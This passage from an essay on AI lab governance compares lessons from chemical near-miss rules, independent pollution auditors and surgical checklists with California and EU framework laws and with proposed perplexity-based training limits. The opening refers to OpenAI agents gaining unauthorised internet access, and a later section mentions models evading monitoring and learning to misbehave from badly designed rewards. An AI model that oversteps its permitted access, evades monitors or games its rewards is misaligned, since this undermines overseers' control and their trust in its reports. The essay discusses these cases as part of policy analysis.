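OSHA requires American chemical plants to investigate any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, even if nothing escaped. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the company must go over the report with everyone whose work it affects. A similar rule might have helped OpenAI. If staff had counted the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May as that kind of near miss, OpenAI would have had to tell the people who ran the package service about the message board weeks before July.

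### Outside audits

American chemical companies must also check every three years that their procedures are adequate and that staff are following them. At least one auditor must know the process, but the auditor can be an employee. Barkett and colleagues want stronger checks for AI, done by evaluators who don't depend on the labs for access or money and who publish their findings. They point to the American board that investigates transport accidents, which is independent of both the aviation regulator and the industry.

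The evidence that an auditor's independence matters is unusually good, though it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

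An AI auditor has a harder job because no instrument measures a model's danger the way a meter measures smoke. But the experiment suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can matter as much as the auditor's honesty.

Current reviews of AI labs depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic invited METR to study the pace of its research. METR saw scores for unreleased models, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the redacted details could help competitors go faster.

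Anthropic has separately begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. Amodei wants legislation to require them at other companies. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the risk assessments Amodei proposes would take place before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Embedded evaluators could catch gradual changes that a visitor would miss. After a year in the office, though, they may come to share their colleagues' idea of what is normal, so the organisation that sends them should replace them from time to time.

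### When people only fill in the form

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff confirmed details such as the patient's identity and where to cut, and counted the sponges afterwards. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after.

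Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist by making them publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| Result | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
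|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the first study, while the changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's checklists may still have helped. If the fall in deaths was real, about 64 fewer patients died among the 106,370 who had surgery after the checklists were introduced. But the fall was far smaller than a health minister would have expected from the first study.

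The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local teams trained staff to use the list. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may also have contributed to the results. In Ontario, hospitals had to report whether they used the checklist, and staff can tick its boxes while they prepare for the operation. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, so they had less to gain.

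A lab could make the same mistake with change records. A manager can easily count how many changes have a complete record, but staff can reach 100% by copying the previous record. The lab would learn more by occasionally planting a flawed proposal and checking whether a reviewer rejects it. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules alone are unlikely to prevent normalization, because organisations can drift while following every rule they have.

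### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

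The European Union's rules come from its AI Act and a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must record what changed in each update to their framework and why, with a version number and a date. They must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

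These laws make it much riskier for a company to change its framework quietly. But neither requires a regulator to approve the change first, and a company can still remove a protection if it publishes an honest explanation. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause. The code says that frameworks should remain at least state of the art, but that standard depends partly on what the leading companies do.

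The Californian law could also discourage precise promises, because a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework but not for writing a vague one. Fixed legal thresholds can also become outdated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which would put them below California's threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained even one model above that threshold. The European threshold is a tenth of California's.

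### Shared limits

None of these measures removes the pressure from competitors, which was the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits and not train models beyond each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. If two rivals both wait six weeks, neither falls behind the other, although both may fall behind a company that didn't sign.

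Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" and increasingly had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

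(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, so it misses whatever the model learns from reinforcement learning later. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of capability:

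| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. He would combine several measures, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the labs. OpenAI had also proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree less than the argument about loss suggests.

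Checking that everyone complies is the harder problem. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. The companies could build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

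Anthropic's voluntary restraint shows why verification matters. The company says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It also says it postponed some training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic decides which research counts, and that nobody outside the company saw the training's original start date. It still accepts that the postponement was real, because Anthropic also disclosed it in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check both claims more directly if they had access to the training schedule and were free to publish what they found.

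Shared limits could also erode. Altman and Brockman want the limits to evolve as safety techniques improve, so the companies would have to decide when to raise them. They would probably face that decision when several had models just below the limit and all of them would gain from a generous reading of the evidence. An approver from outside one project would then not be independent enough. The companies would need someone outside all of them to compare each new limit with the first one as well as the previous one.
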